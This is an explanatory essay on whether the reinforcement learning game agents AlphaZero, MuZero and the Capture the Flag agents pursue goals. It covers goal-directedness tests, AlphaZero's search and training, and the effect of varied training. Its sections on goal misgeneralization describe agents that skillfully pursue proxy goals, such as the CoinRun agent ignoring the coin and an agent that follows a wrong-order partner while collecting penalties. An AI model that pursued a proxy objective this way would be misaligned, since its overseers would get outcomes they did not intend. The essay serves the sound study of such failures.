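# Did AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag Agents Pursue Goals? Consistency in Play and the Role of Varied Training

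## What would show that a game-playing agent pursues a goal?

AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag agents are game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced between 2017 and 2019. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) described AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in the same three games while planning with a learned model of the game. The Capture the Flag agents played in teams in the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg and colleagues, 2018) reported that these agents exceeded the win rate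 of strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

DeepMind made all three with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a numerical score. People worried about AI safety have long expected this kind of training to produce systems that seek goals. Rohin Shah's 2018 essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes a common version of the worry, which is that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans, and if their goals are even slightly wrong, those plans will work against us. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways a system could end up with the wrong goal. Its designers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing and still get a system that pursues something else.

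A common reply is that real reinforcement learning agents never looked much like this, and instead had collections of habits that worked impressively in situations they had practiced but failed just outside them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent support for this reply. The researchers tested trained Atari agents on easier versions of their games. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and agents had learned to infer the ball's height from that paddle. When the researchers froze the opponent's paddle as the ball came back, the agents played worse. Ordinary people who had practiced for ten to fifteen minutes did better on the altered version of 13 games out of 15. The most robust of the pixel-based agents lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

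AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag agents are the strongest evidence that game-playing agents can pursue goals, because they kept playing to win across an enormous variety of situations within their games. Two questions remain: what would show that they pursued winning, and why they differ from the Pong agents.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning agent

An agent receives an observation, such as a chess position or the pixels on a screen. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns the observation into an action. At some point the game returns a reward, perhaps +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The cycle repeats, often millions of times.

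This procedure selects policies by the reward their actions earn in training, without directly giving the network the goal of winning. Any policy that earns enough reward can survive. It may have come to track winning, or it may track a proxy that merely correlated with winning during training.

The features of play that coincided with winning depend on the training distribution, which is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often it meets each. The distribution's breadth is how much those situations vary, and in which features. In self-play, an agent learns by playing against itself or copies of itself. The distribution shifts as the agent improves, because a better opponent produces different positions. A situation is out of distribution if training contained none of its kind.

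The architecture is the agent's design, as opposed to its experience. It includes the type of network, any memory and any search built around the network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that one architecture could be both general and strong. But that generality belongs to the architecture, not to any single trained network. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero's success at three games doesn't show whether any one of them, such as the chess network, had a goal.

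### Why winning familiar games proves little

Shah's essay compares two tic-tac-toe programs that play identically. One reads the rules and calculates the best move, and the other looks up each position in a table of good moves. If we reverse the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anybody. On Shah's account, saying that a system has a goal is useful because it lets us predict what the system will do in circumstances that are new to it.

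Changing the rules is a stricter test than the question about AlphaZero needs, because it changes what counts as winning. A less strict test keeps the objective and changes the situation. Goal pursuit here means behavior that one objective predicts well across varied situations, and the term implies nothing about consciousness or desire. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) similarly hold in *Goal Misgeneralization* that behavior can be consistent with a goal even if the network contains no representation of one.

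The choice of changes matters, because some will not reveal that an agent can be drawn away from its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to walk to a goal square on a grid, then mirrored and rotated the grid and swapped the start with the goal. These changes did not make the task harder, and they made no statistically significant difference to the model's play. But when the researchers added a useless key to the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were steps towards the key.

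### The agents-and-devices test

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns into a calculation the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we describe a thing as having goals when that is the efficient way to predict it. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than saying it "wants" to reach the ground. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description work about equally well. A mechanical description of the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. The paper makes this point about the network alone, without search.

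Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the test to ask how trained agents behave out of distribution. Write τ for a trajectory, the record of what the system did in one episode. Two hypotheses compete to predict it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

$$p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

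The upper formula gives the probability of τ under the agent hypothesis, that the system optimizes some reward R. It multiplies the probability that something optimizing R would produce τ by R's prior weight η, then sums over all candidates R. The lower formula does the same for the device hypothesis, that the system runs some fixed policy d. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

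Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with colored balloons in it. The triangle counted as a device if its moves were better explained by a simple reflex, which chose each move from the kind of cell in front and the last move made. It counted as an agent if they were better explained by a goal of reaching some balloon, which it pursued by usually taking a best step and occasionally making a mistake. Their method classified running in circles and following the walls as device behavior. Heading straight for a balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. The method also classified a 66-step route as an agent's, although 36 steps would have been enough. That is the right result, because an agent can pursue a goal inefficiently.

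Langosco and colleagues then scripted four kinds of behavior in a 20-by-20 grid to imitate ways a trained policy might generalize. Lower scores mean better predictions.

| Behavior | Agent score, −log p_agt | Device score, −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training place; walks straight to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; walks straight to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
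| Start moved; wanders at random unless it hits its memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Start and goal both moved; walks straight to the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test can separate a goal from a habit, but passing it doesn't mean that the goal is the intended one, because the policy that walks to the old place passes as easily as the one that finds the real goal. To tell whether the goal is the intended one, one has to check which R predicted the policy's behavior.

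The result also depends on which devices are on the list. A device that sees one cell ahead is a weak competitor, and a table with an entry for every square of one fixed maze would predict the walk to a fixed goal perfectly well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this sort that such measures only show how well a model fits a system. They also ask how anyone could tell the goal of winning a match from the goal of winning it by some margin. The objection has force, but in a game it is partly an experimental question: find a position where the two goals recommend different moves. (Whether a chess program that passes deserves to be called goal-directed at all is a further dispute.)

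Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and doesn't naturally fit systems of several agents. For chess or Capture the Flag, it offers a way to reason about evidence but is unlikely to produce a number.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent has learned to reach a target in a set of mazes, and we test it on new ones. With made-up figures, its chance of reaching the target in a new maze might be 0.9 under the goal hypothesis and 0.25 under the habit hypothesis, on which it repeats turns that used to work. Each success would then multiply the odds in favor of the goal hypothesis by 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. Five successes in independent mazes would multiply them by 3.6⁵, or about 600. Four successes and one failure would multiply them by about 22.

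Both hypotheses predict success equally well on the old mazes, so success there leaves the odds between them unchanged, however often it is repeated. New mazes that closely resemble the old ones provide little more evidence. If habit alone would succeed 80% of the time, five successes shift the odds by less than 2 to 1. And if the target always stands in a corner, we can't tell whether the agent is going to the target or to the corner, however many mazes we try.

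A graded measure of goal-directedness also depends on the range of situations in which we observe the agent. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a policy by how much better we can predict its choices by assuming it optimizes a given utility function than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right with equal probability. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it always does, it scores 0.69, the maximum. Under their definition, a mouse that always turns left scores 0 when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and 0.69 when the cheese is always on the left, even though it behaves the same way in both cases.

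### Failing by incapacity and failing by the wrong goal

An agent that does badly in a new situation may no longer act competently towards any goal, which is a capability failure, or it may stay competent but pursue a proxy instead of the intended objective, which is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward out of distribution combined with behavior that the agent hypothesis predicts better than the device hypothesis. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, since otherwise the failure is one of capability.

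Shah and colleagues showed both failures in a single agent. Its task was to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skillfully past every obstacle, kept collecting penalties, and scored far below a policy that moved at random. It could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop. In the best-known case of the second failure, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin it was supposed to collect.

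The distinction between incompetence and pursuing the wrong goal matters because the two need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world should make the agent more competent. But if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement makes it better at achieving the wrong goal.

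The Pong agents are harder to classify. Their falling scores look like incapacity, but they had been skillfully tracking the opponent's paddle, which happened to follow the ball. We can't identify the kind of failure from a falling score alone, so we also have to look at what the agent does instead.

### Breadth or architecture

One explanation for the consistent play of AlphaZero, MuZero and the Capture the Flag agents is that their training was varied. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the reasoning. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training on such levels never penalizes perfect pursuit of the proxy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one training level in a thousand does distinguish the two goals. A policy that perfectly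 pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.001 of average reward, so training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum may well leave that policy in place. The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it suggests that even a huge number of levels won't prevent an agent from learning the proxy if the feature that separates it from the true goal hardly ever varies.

The rival explanation is that the agents' architecture, perhaps, makes them look as if they pursue a goal. AlphaZero and MuZero search through possible continuations before each move, whether or not the position is familiar. Blüml and colleagues offer some support for the idea that design matters. Their agents all trained on the unmodified Atari games, but those that used a list of objects and a decision tree lost only about 20% of their performance overall on modified versions, the smallest drop of any. Changing the design mattered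 more than changing the learning algorithm, though the decision-tree agents also did much worse on many of the games whose play had changed.

Varying either the training or the design while holding the other fixed can help distinguish the two explanations. If breadth of training matters most, training a given design on more variation in the feature that separates the goal from its proxy should make its behavior more goal-like, and changing the design while keeping the same training should make little difference. If architecture matters most, removing the search or the memory should bring the habits back even after broad training, and a good design should keep its goal even after narrow training. Both explanations could be partly right. Shah and colleagues point out that when several goals fit the training data, the biases of the network and the learning algorithm help determine which one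 the agent learns, so the breadth needed may depend on the design.

Comparing the three successful systems with each other can't separate the effect of varied experience from the effect of design, because each system combined varied experience with an elaborate design. Self-play makes the two effects even harder to separate. If AlphaZero trains without search, it plays worse, so the games it learns from change too. A cleaner test would be to remove the search only after training, or to train two designs on exactly the same levels.

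## How does AlphaZero choose a move, and where does winning enter?

AlphaZero's two main parts are a neural network, which learned from self-play, and a search procedure, which DeepMind's programmers wrote. *Learning to Play* traces this arrangement to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. Earlier chess engines relied on evaluation rules that strong human players helped write. AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of the game, and had to learn its own evaluation. So if AlphaZero pursues winning, that could come from the code, the learned network, or both.

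The network takes in a position and returns a policy and a value estimate. The policy, p, is a list of move probabilities showing how promising each move seems before AlphaZero looks ahead. The value estimate, v, predicts the final result as a number from -1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

The separate networks for chess, shogi and Go aren't interchangeable because their outputs represent different moves. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the chess network has outputs for 4,672 possible moves and the shogi network for 11,259. The Go network has 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

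### One simulation, from the root to a leaf and back

AlphaZero chooses moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and averages how promising they look. The name comes from older programs that evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero uses its value estimate v instead of random games.

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. For each move it stores the network's prior probability P, the number N of simulations that have passed through the move, and the average value Q of the positions those simulations reached. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move.

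A simulation starts at the root and takes the move with the highest score under this rule:

$$Q + C \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{1+N}$$

N_parent is the number of simulations that have passed through the position where the choice arises. The first term is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N grows. C scales the bonus. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which C rises slowly as the search goes on.

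The simulation applies the same rule at each following position until it reaches one that is new to the tree, called a leaf. The network supplies a v for the leaf and a P for each move from it. The program then carries v back along the path to the root, adding 1 to each N and updating each Q. Because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other, v is negated at every other step. The search therefore chooses the opponent's moves as if the opponent were also playing to win and judged positions with the same network.

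When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the root move with the most visits. A high Q based on three or four visits may be a fluke, but a move usually gets hundreds of visits only if the search keeps evaluating it well.

Older chess engines assumed best play by both sides and scored each move by the position at the end of that line, so one badly misjudged position could decide the move. AlphaZero averages the network's evaluations of many positions, and the preprint argues that the errors in them then tend to cancel out.

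### How estimated results overrule a habit

As an invented example, suppose a position has had 100 visits and C is 1.25. The network assigns move A a much higher probability than move B, but the positions after B have received better evaluations.

| Move | Prior P | Average value Q | Visits N | Bonus | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 40 | 1.25 × 0.60 × 10 / 41 ≈ 0.18 | 0.28 |
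| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 5 | 1.25 × 0.05 × 10 / 6 ≈ 0.10 | 0.40 |

The next simulation follows B, although the network gave A twelve times the probability. If the two averages stayed the same, and ignoring other moves, the next 40 simulations would all go to B. B would then have 45 visits to A's 40, and AlphaZero would prefer B to A. But if the search had stopped at 100 visits, A would still have been ahead of B. The estimated results can therefore outweigh the network's learned probabilities, but only if the search runs enough simulations.

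The same thing happens in real positions. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built to reproduce AlphaZero in chess, on endgames with three or four pieces. For these endgames, tablebases (databases of solved positions) give the correct result of every move. In one position, moving the queen to g1 wins, while a1 only draws. The network gave the drawing move a slightly higher prior, 0.107 against 0.097, but it valued the position after the winning move at 0.35, compared with 0.01 after the drawing move. The search switched to the winning move after only a few simulations.

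A bad value estimate can also make the search choose the wrong move. In another of their positions, the network overrated a king move that draws, giving it the highest prior and the highest value. The search kept choosing that move until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

### What training rewards

AlphaZero learns from games in which it uses the full search to choose the moves for both sides. At the end of a game, the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. For each position in the game, the program stores z from the point of view of the player to move. It also stores π, the share of the search's visits that each move received. It then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

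$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If v was 0.2, the squared error is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term is smallest when p matches π, so it trains the network to predict the move probabilities produced by its own search. The full formula also includes a small penalty for large network weights.

Only the first term contains the result of the game, z, so AlphaZero's policy never learns from z directly. If AlphaZero plays a poor move and wins anyway, the win does not reinforce that move, and p shifts towards the moves the search visited most. Winning affects the policy only indirectly, because results train v, v guides the search, and the search trains p. A better p then makes the next search more efficient.

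In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues observed this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their agent used AlphaZero's method, though DeepMind hadn't trained it. The researchers set up positions that the agent could win only by completing a pattern that Hex players teach to beginners. During training, the agent began to pass these tests with its search before its network could pass them alone, so the network was in effect copying what the search had already worked out.

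DeepMind also built some variety into the training games. According to Zahavy and colleagues, AlphaZero picks its first 30 moves in each game at random, with probabilities based on their visit counts, and then always takes the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root, so the search sometimes explores moves to which the network gives a low probability.

### How much of the objective is programmed

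DeepMind built winning into AlphaZero's training loss, through the game result z, and into its search. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores it exactly by the rules instead of using the network's estimate. DeepMind also wrote the selection rule that steers simulations towards moves with high Q, so even an untrained AlphaZero has a procedure for seeking good results.

That procedure achieves very little without a trained network. DeepMind reports that AlphaZero played completely at random at first, even though it already used the same search and the same exact scoring of finished games as it did at the end of training. From the opening position in chess, 800 simulations almost never reach checkmate, so nearly all the numbers the search averages are values of v, which are noise in an untrained network. AlphaZero had to learn which unfinished positions tend to lead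 to wins.

As a game gets shorter, exact results matter more relative to estimates because the search can reach the end of the game. In one of Haque and colleagues' endgames, Leela chose a drawing king move over a winning pawn move for more than 2,000 simulations. At about 2,200, the tree became deep enough to confirm the win, and the exact result corrected the estimate, so the pawn move's Q jumped. Leela played the pawn move from 2,700 simulations on.

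One of Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs from the previous section calculated its moves from the rules, and the other looked them up in a table. If we reversed the rules of chess, so that the player who gives checkmate loses, and gave AlphaZero the new rules without retraining it, it should behave like a mixture of the two. Near the end of the game, its search would score checkmates correctly and avoid giving one. Earlier on, v would still be high for positions that used to be winning, so AlphaZero would play skillfully towards a loss. For most of a game, then, AlphaZero's learned prediction of winning is the objective that guides its moves. Experiments are needed to show whether that prediction stays accurate in positions unlike those in training.

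In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in the program's play. Some of that consistency is built in, because the program compares moves on the same scale, the estimated result, on every turn of every game. But AlphaZero developed its skill at recognizing distant advantages, such as the long-term compensation for a sacrificed piece, through self-play.

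### How well the network plays without search

One way to measure the search's contribution is to switch it off after training and always play the move with the highest p. Researchers usually report the difference in Elo, a rating system in which only the gap between two players matters. The chance that player *a* beats player *b* is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}$$

where R stands for a player's rating. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

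Zahavy and colleagues put AlphaZero's policy network alone about 1,000 Elo points below the full program at chess. By the Elo formula, the network without search should score about 0.3% against the full program. The gap was wider in Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Even so, the network alone came close to the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

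Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, also tested how a program plays from its value estimates alone, without the policy. They ran a tournament between chess programs and gave each program 10,000 puzzles to solve from the first move to the last.

| Program | Version | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
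| AlphaZero | Value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Search, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Search added about 690 points to AlphaZero's policy here, which is less than Zahavy and colleagues' figure. The size of the gap depends on how much search the full program gets. In both programs, the learned estimate of winning made a better player than the learned habit did. (The comparison flatters the value estimate a little, since using it to pick a move means looking at the position that each move leads to.)

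The policy can still play well without search. In Haque and colleagues' endgames of queen against rook, the policy of a strong Leela network threw away a win or a draw in 4,011 of about 1.6 million positions, or one in 400. With 400 simulations, the number of mistakes fell to 46. Most of the time, the policy's habits agree with the goal, and search helps in the remaining positions. But the policy in all these tests was trained throughout to imitate a search, so we can't tell from these results how the network would play if it had never had one to learn from.

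### What the objective leaves out

AlphaZero maximizes its expected result, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as -1, so "playing to win" is a slightly loose description. Suppose one move gives a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, and another gives a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of drawing. The first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.3, so AlphaZero should choose the second, even though it wins half as often.

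The objective also doesn't depend on the size or speed of a win. Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards. With a discount of 1% per move, a win after 20 moves would be worth 0.82, and a win after 200 moves only 0.13. Zahavy and colleagues state that AlphaZero has no such discount, so both wins are worth 1. Delay can still turn a winning position into a draw, because a chess game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. DeepMind also scored chess and shogi training games as draws if they exceeded a maximum length.

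As a result, AlphaZero-style programs don't always win as quickly as they could when they are far ahead. Lovering and colleagues found a Hex position in which their agent could win at once, but its search usually selected a move that won one turn later. When the agent played against itself 100 times from another won position, it took more moves than it needed in 49 games. In that position, nearly every available move had a value above 0.98.

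The selection rule explains why such moves look aimless. If all moves have the same Q, only the bonus separates them, and visits end up roughly in proportion to P. So when every move wins, the network's move probabilities determine the choice, because the search finds no move better than the others.

Go programs behaved in the same way. Commentators called AlphaGo's move 167 "slack" in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and Lovering and colleagues suspect the same cause. *SAI* (2019) attributes two more weak endgame moves to AlphaGo's win-or-lose reward. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that programs of this type often win by a small margin.

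Slack moves help answer Rajcic and Søgaard's question about winning versus winning by a margin, because these programs' moves in won positions fit plain winning better. Slack moves also show how easily a tester could mistake a program's lack of preference among winning moves for an inability to play some of them. Lovering and colleagues found that the agent used the Hex patterns less often when it had other ways to win. To find out whether it could use the patterns, the researchers had to build positions where nothing else would win.

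Some odd endgame play is harmful, though. According to a report on the Leela Chess Zero blog, written after the program won a championship final by 52.5 to 47.5, Leela ground opponents down instead of going for the quickest mate and sometimes failed to convert winning positions.

Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018) describes a stranger case. Leela's search could check a database of solved endgames to see whether a position was won, drawn or lost, but not how to make progress in it. With seven pieces on the board and a 99% chance of winning, Leela would sometimes give away material to reach a six-piece position that the database listed as won, because the search valued that position at 100%. The listing assumed perfect play from then on. Leela had to continue without help, could not play perfectly, and often failed to win.

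Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced an extra network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game. The developers hoped to use it to make the search take shorter routes to a win and do less "shuffling".

In Go, rewarding the score itself, the obvious remedy, can make a program play worse. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning by half a point and otherwise loses by half a point. Another gives a 10% chance of winning by 50 points and otherwise loses by three. The average margins are 0.4 and 2.3 points, so a program that maximized its average score would choose the second move, which loses nine times out of ten. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) adds that training on the score may be unstable because a single point can change the winner.

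The SAI project instead trained its network to estimate how the chance of winning would change if one side received bonus points. The program can then choose moves by its chance of winning with a handicap, which makes it less likely to waste points when it is ahead. Human reviewers found that it played fewer weak moves than Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modeled on AlphaGo Zero.

KataGo, another open-source Go program, keeps the +1 for a win and -1 for a loss and adds a smaller reward for the score. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives the added term as

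$$c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

In this formula, x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network expects at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and π is the ordinary constant. For most of KataGo's main training run, c was 0.4. With that value, on a 19-by-19 board, finishing 19 points better than expected adds 0.2, while finishing 190 points better adds only 0.37, so KataGo has little to gain by gambling on a huge win. Raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points would also add 0.2. KataGo can therefore accept a somewhat greater risk of losing in return for a better score, a trade that AlphaZero's objective does not reward.

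## Does AlphaZero still play to win in positions unlike its training games?

AlphaZero's search favors moves that lead to high value estimates, so it can play to win in an unfamiliar position only if those estimates are still roughly right. Testing this requires positions that its self-play did not produce. DeepMind's famous matches contained fewer of these than one might expect. Chess puzzles composed to fool computers and Go played under altered settings are harder tests.

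### Matches from openings AlphaZero did not choose

Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. McGourty's *AlphaZero really is that good* (2018) gives the score as 574.5 to 425.5, counting draws as half a point. By the Elo formula that is a lead of only about 52 points, but strong chess programs draw so often that their ratings stay close together.

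This match began from the normal starting position, as AlphaZero's training games had, so DeepMind also ran matches from twelve openings common in human play. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every one. However, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had discovered the common human openings during self-play and played them often, so its network had already trained on many similar positions.

Playing Stockfish probably led AlphaZero into more unfamiliar positions than the openings did. Stockfish used hand-written evaluation rules and examined about 60 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000, so its moves must sometimes have led to positions that AlphaZero would not have reached by playing itself. A program that had only memorized good replies to its own moves would have struggled.

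The openings from the 2016 championship were a harder test. Both programs rated many of them as unbalanced, and both lost more games from them, though AlphaZero still won the match convincingly. Its results were weaker when it played Black, which McGourty names as one of only two conditions in which AlphaZero began to show "feet of clay".

The same weakness had appeared in 2017, when DeepMind played an earlier version against Stockfish from popular openings, with 50 games for each color. According to ChessBase, a chess news site, AlphaZero won clearly with White every time. With Black it lost narrowly in three openings:

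| Opening | Won as Black | Lost as Black | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen's Gambit | 1 | 2 | 47 |
| Grünfeld | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| Sicilian, Kan variation | 3 | 7 | 40 |

A difference of one or two games in 50 means little, so only the Kan result suggests a real problem.

AlphaZero also had trouble as Black when Stockfish could use an opening book, a library of prepared first moves. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018) reports that Stockfish then won a substantial number of games with White, though not enough to win the match. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero lost some of these games because DeepMind had it choose its opening moves with a little randomness, to avoid repeating the same game against a fixed book.

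A program that loses more often from a bad position may still be trying to win. Zahavy and colleagues later played AlphaZero against a closely related program from 74 openings that Matthew Sadler had picked because they gave one side a strong advantage. The related program was slightly stronger, and its main player scored 68% as White but 40% as Black. Both players were trying to win in every game, and the gap between those scores came mostly from the openings.

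A better sign of a faulty goal would be skillful play towards something other than winning. Sadler studied AlphaZero's games and described no such play. Silver and colleagues quote him saying that it could "impose its style of play across a very wide range of positions", but a program could carry a style from one position to another out of habit. AlphaZero's wins are better evidence that it played to win, because Stockfish would have exploited a style that didn't suit the position.

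DeepMind also handicapped AlphaZero by giving it less time than its opponents. With a tenth of Stockfish's time it still won the match, and Stockfish did better only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion program, and still won 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time. So AlphaZero's play doesn't depend on very long searches. But having less time makes the search shallower, not the positions less familiar, so these results don't show how accurate its value estimate is in unfamiliar positions.

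### Why self-play leaves gaps

AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. Every game started from the same position, and AlphaZero chose the moves for both sides, so even this much training may have missed many kinds of positions.

Zahavy and colleagues explain that exploration helps a program find good moves, but once the program has become confident about them, it rarely visits the positions that follow from bad ones. This is a serious problem for people who want to analyze their own games, which are full of bad moves, though it doesn't matter if the program only ever plays from the starting position against a strong opponent.

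The search can also let some errors survive, because AlphaZero corrects its estimate of a position's value only by playing through similar positions and seeing who wins. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess position that the network judged to be good for White when it was good for Black. The ordinary search never played into that position, so the mistake never showed up in the training data. The paper proposes a modified search that steers toward such positions so that training can correct the network's errors.

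AlphaZero's training was therefore enormous but systematically missed some kinds of positions. One way to test whether breadth of training explains its consistent play is to add those positions to its training without changing the network or the search.

### Go with other boards and other rules

In Go, Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, and then AlphaZero's Go network, on the full 19-by-19 board with komi fixed at the standard 7.5 points.

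AlphaGo Zero's network could not detect a different komi, because none of its inputs showed the komi. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) list those inputs as 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. Eight showed the player's own stones at the latest turns, eight showed the opponent's, and one showed whose turn it was.

If White is on course to finish 4 points behind on the board, White wins by 3.5 points with a komi of 7.5 but loses by 3.5 with a komi of 0.5. The network receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same value estimate and move probabilities. As with the reversed chess rules, the search can correct the mistake only near the end of the game, and until then the program would play competently for a result that now loses. Programs of this type often win by a small margin, so even a modest change in komi could turn many of their wins into losses.

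Training for longer at a komi of 7.5 points wouldn't help at all. Training at many komi values would help only a little unless the network also received the komi as an input, because otherwise it could learn only an average over all of them.

A different board size causes a more basic failure, because the Go network's outputs match the points of a 19-by-19 board and do not fit a 9-by-9 board without changes. This failure is not evidence that AlphaZero learned a wrong goal.

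### What KataGo's varied training bought

KataGo's author, David Wu, avoided both problems by varying the settings during self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* lists what he changed from game to game:

| Feature | How it varied in KataGo's training |
|---|---|
| Board size | 19 by 19 in 37.5% of games, and in half of them after the first two days; otherwise 9 by 9 up to 18 by 18, with larger boards more common |
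| Komi | Usually between 4 and 10 points; in 5% of games, spread about ten times as widely |
| Rules | Two versions of the rule against repeating a position; suicide moves sometimes legal |
| Handicaps | In 5% of games, Black could receive up to three free moves |
| Strange openings | In 5% of games, an early move picked from a few random ones, with komi adjusted to make the game fair |
| Unusual moves | In 2.5% of positions, a side branch that tried a move the search might not play |

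Only about 1% of the 4.2 million games in the main training run used a small 9-by-9 board, but that was still roughly 40,000 games.

Wu wanted to make KataGo useful to amateurs who want to analyze their games. They use different rules and komi, play with handicaps, and reach positions where both sides have played badly. He expected the variety to have little effect on KataGo's overall strength.

The main benefit was that one network could play under all these settings, whereas nearly all the other major Go programs modeled on AlphaZero worked with only one board size and one set of rules. The variety also didn't prevent KataGo from becoming very strong under standard conditions. On a 19-by-19 board with a komi of 7.5, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, when both programs searched equally. It had used about a fiftieth of the computation in training.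 (Wu credits other improvements for that saving.)

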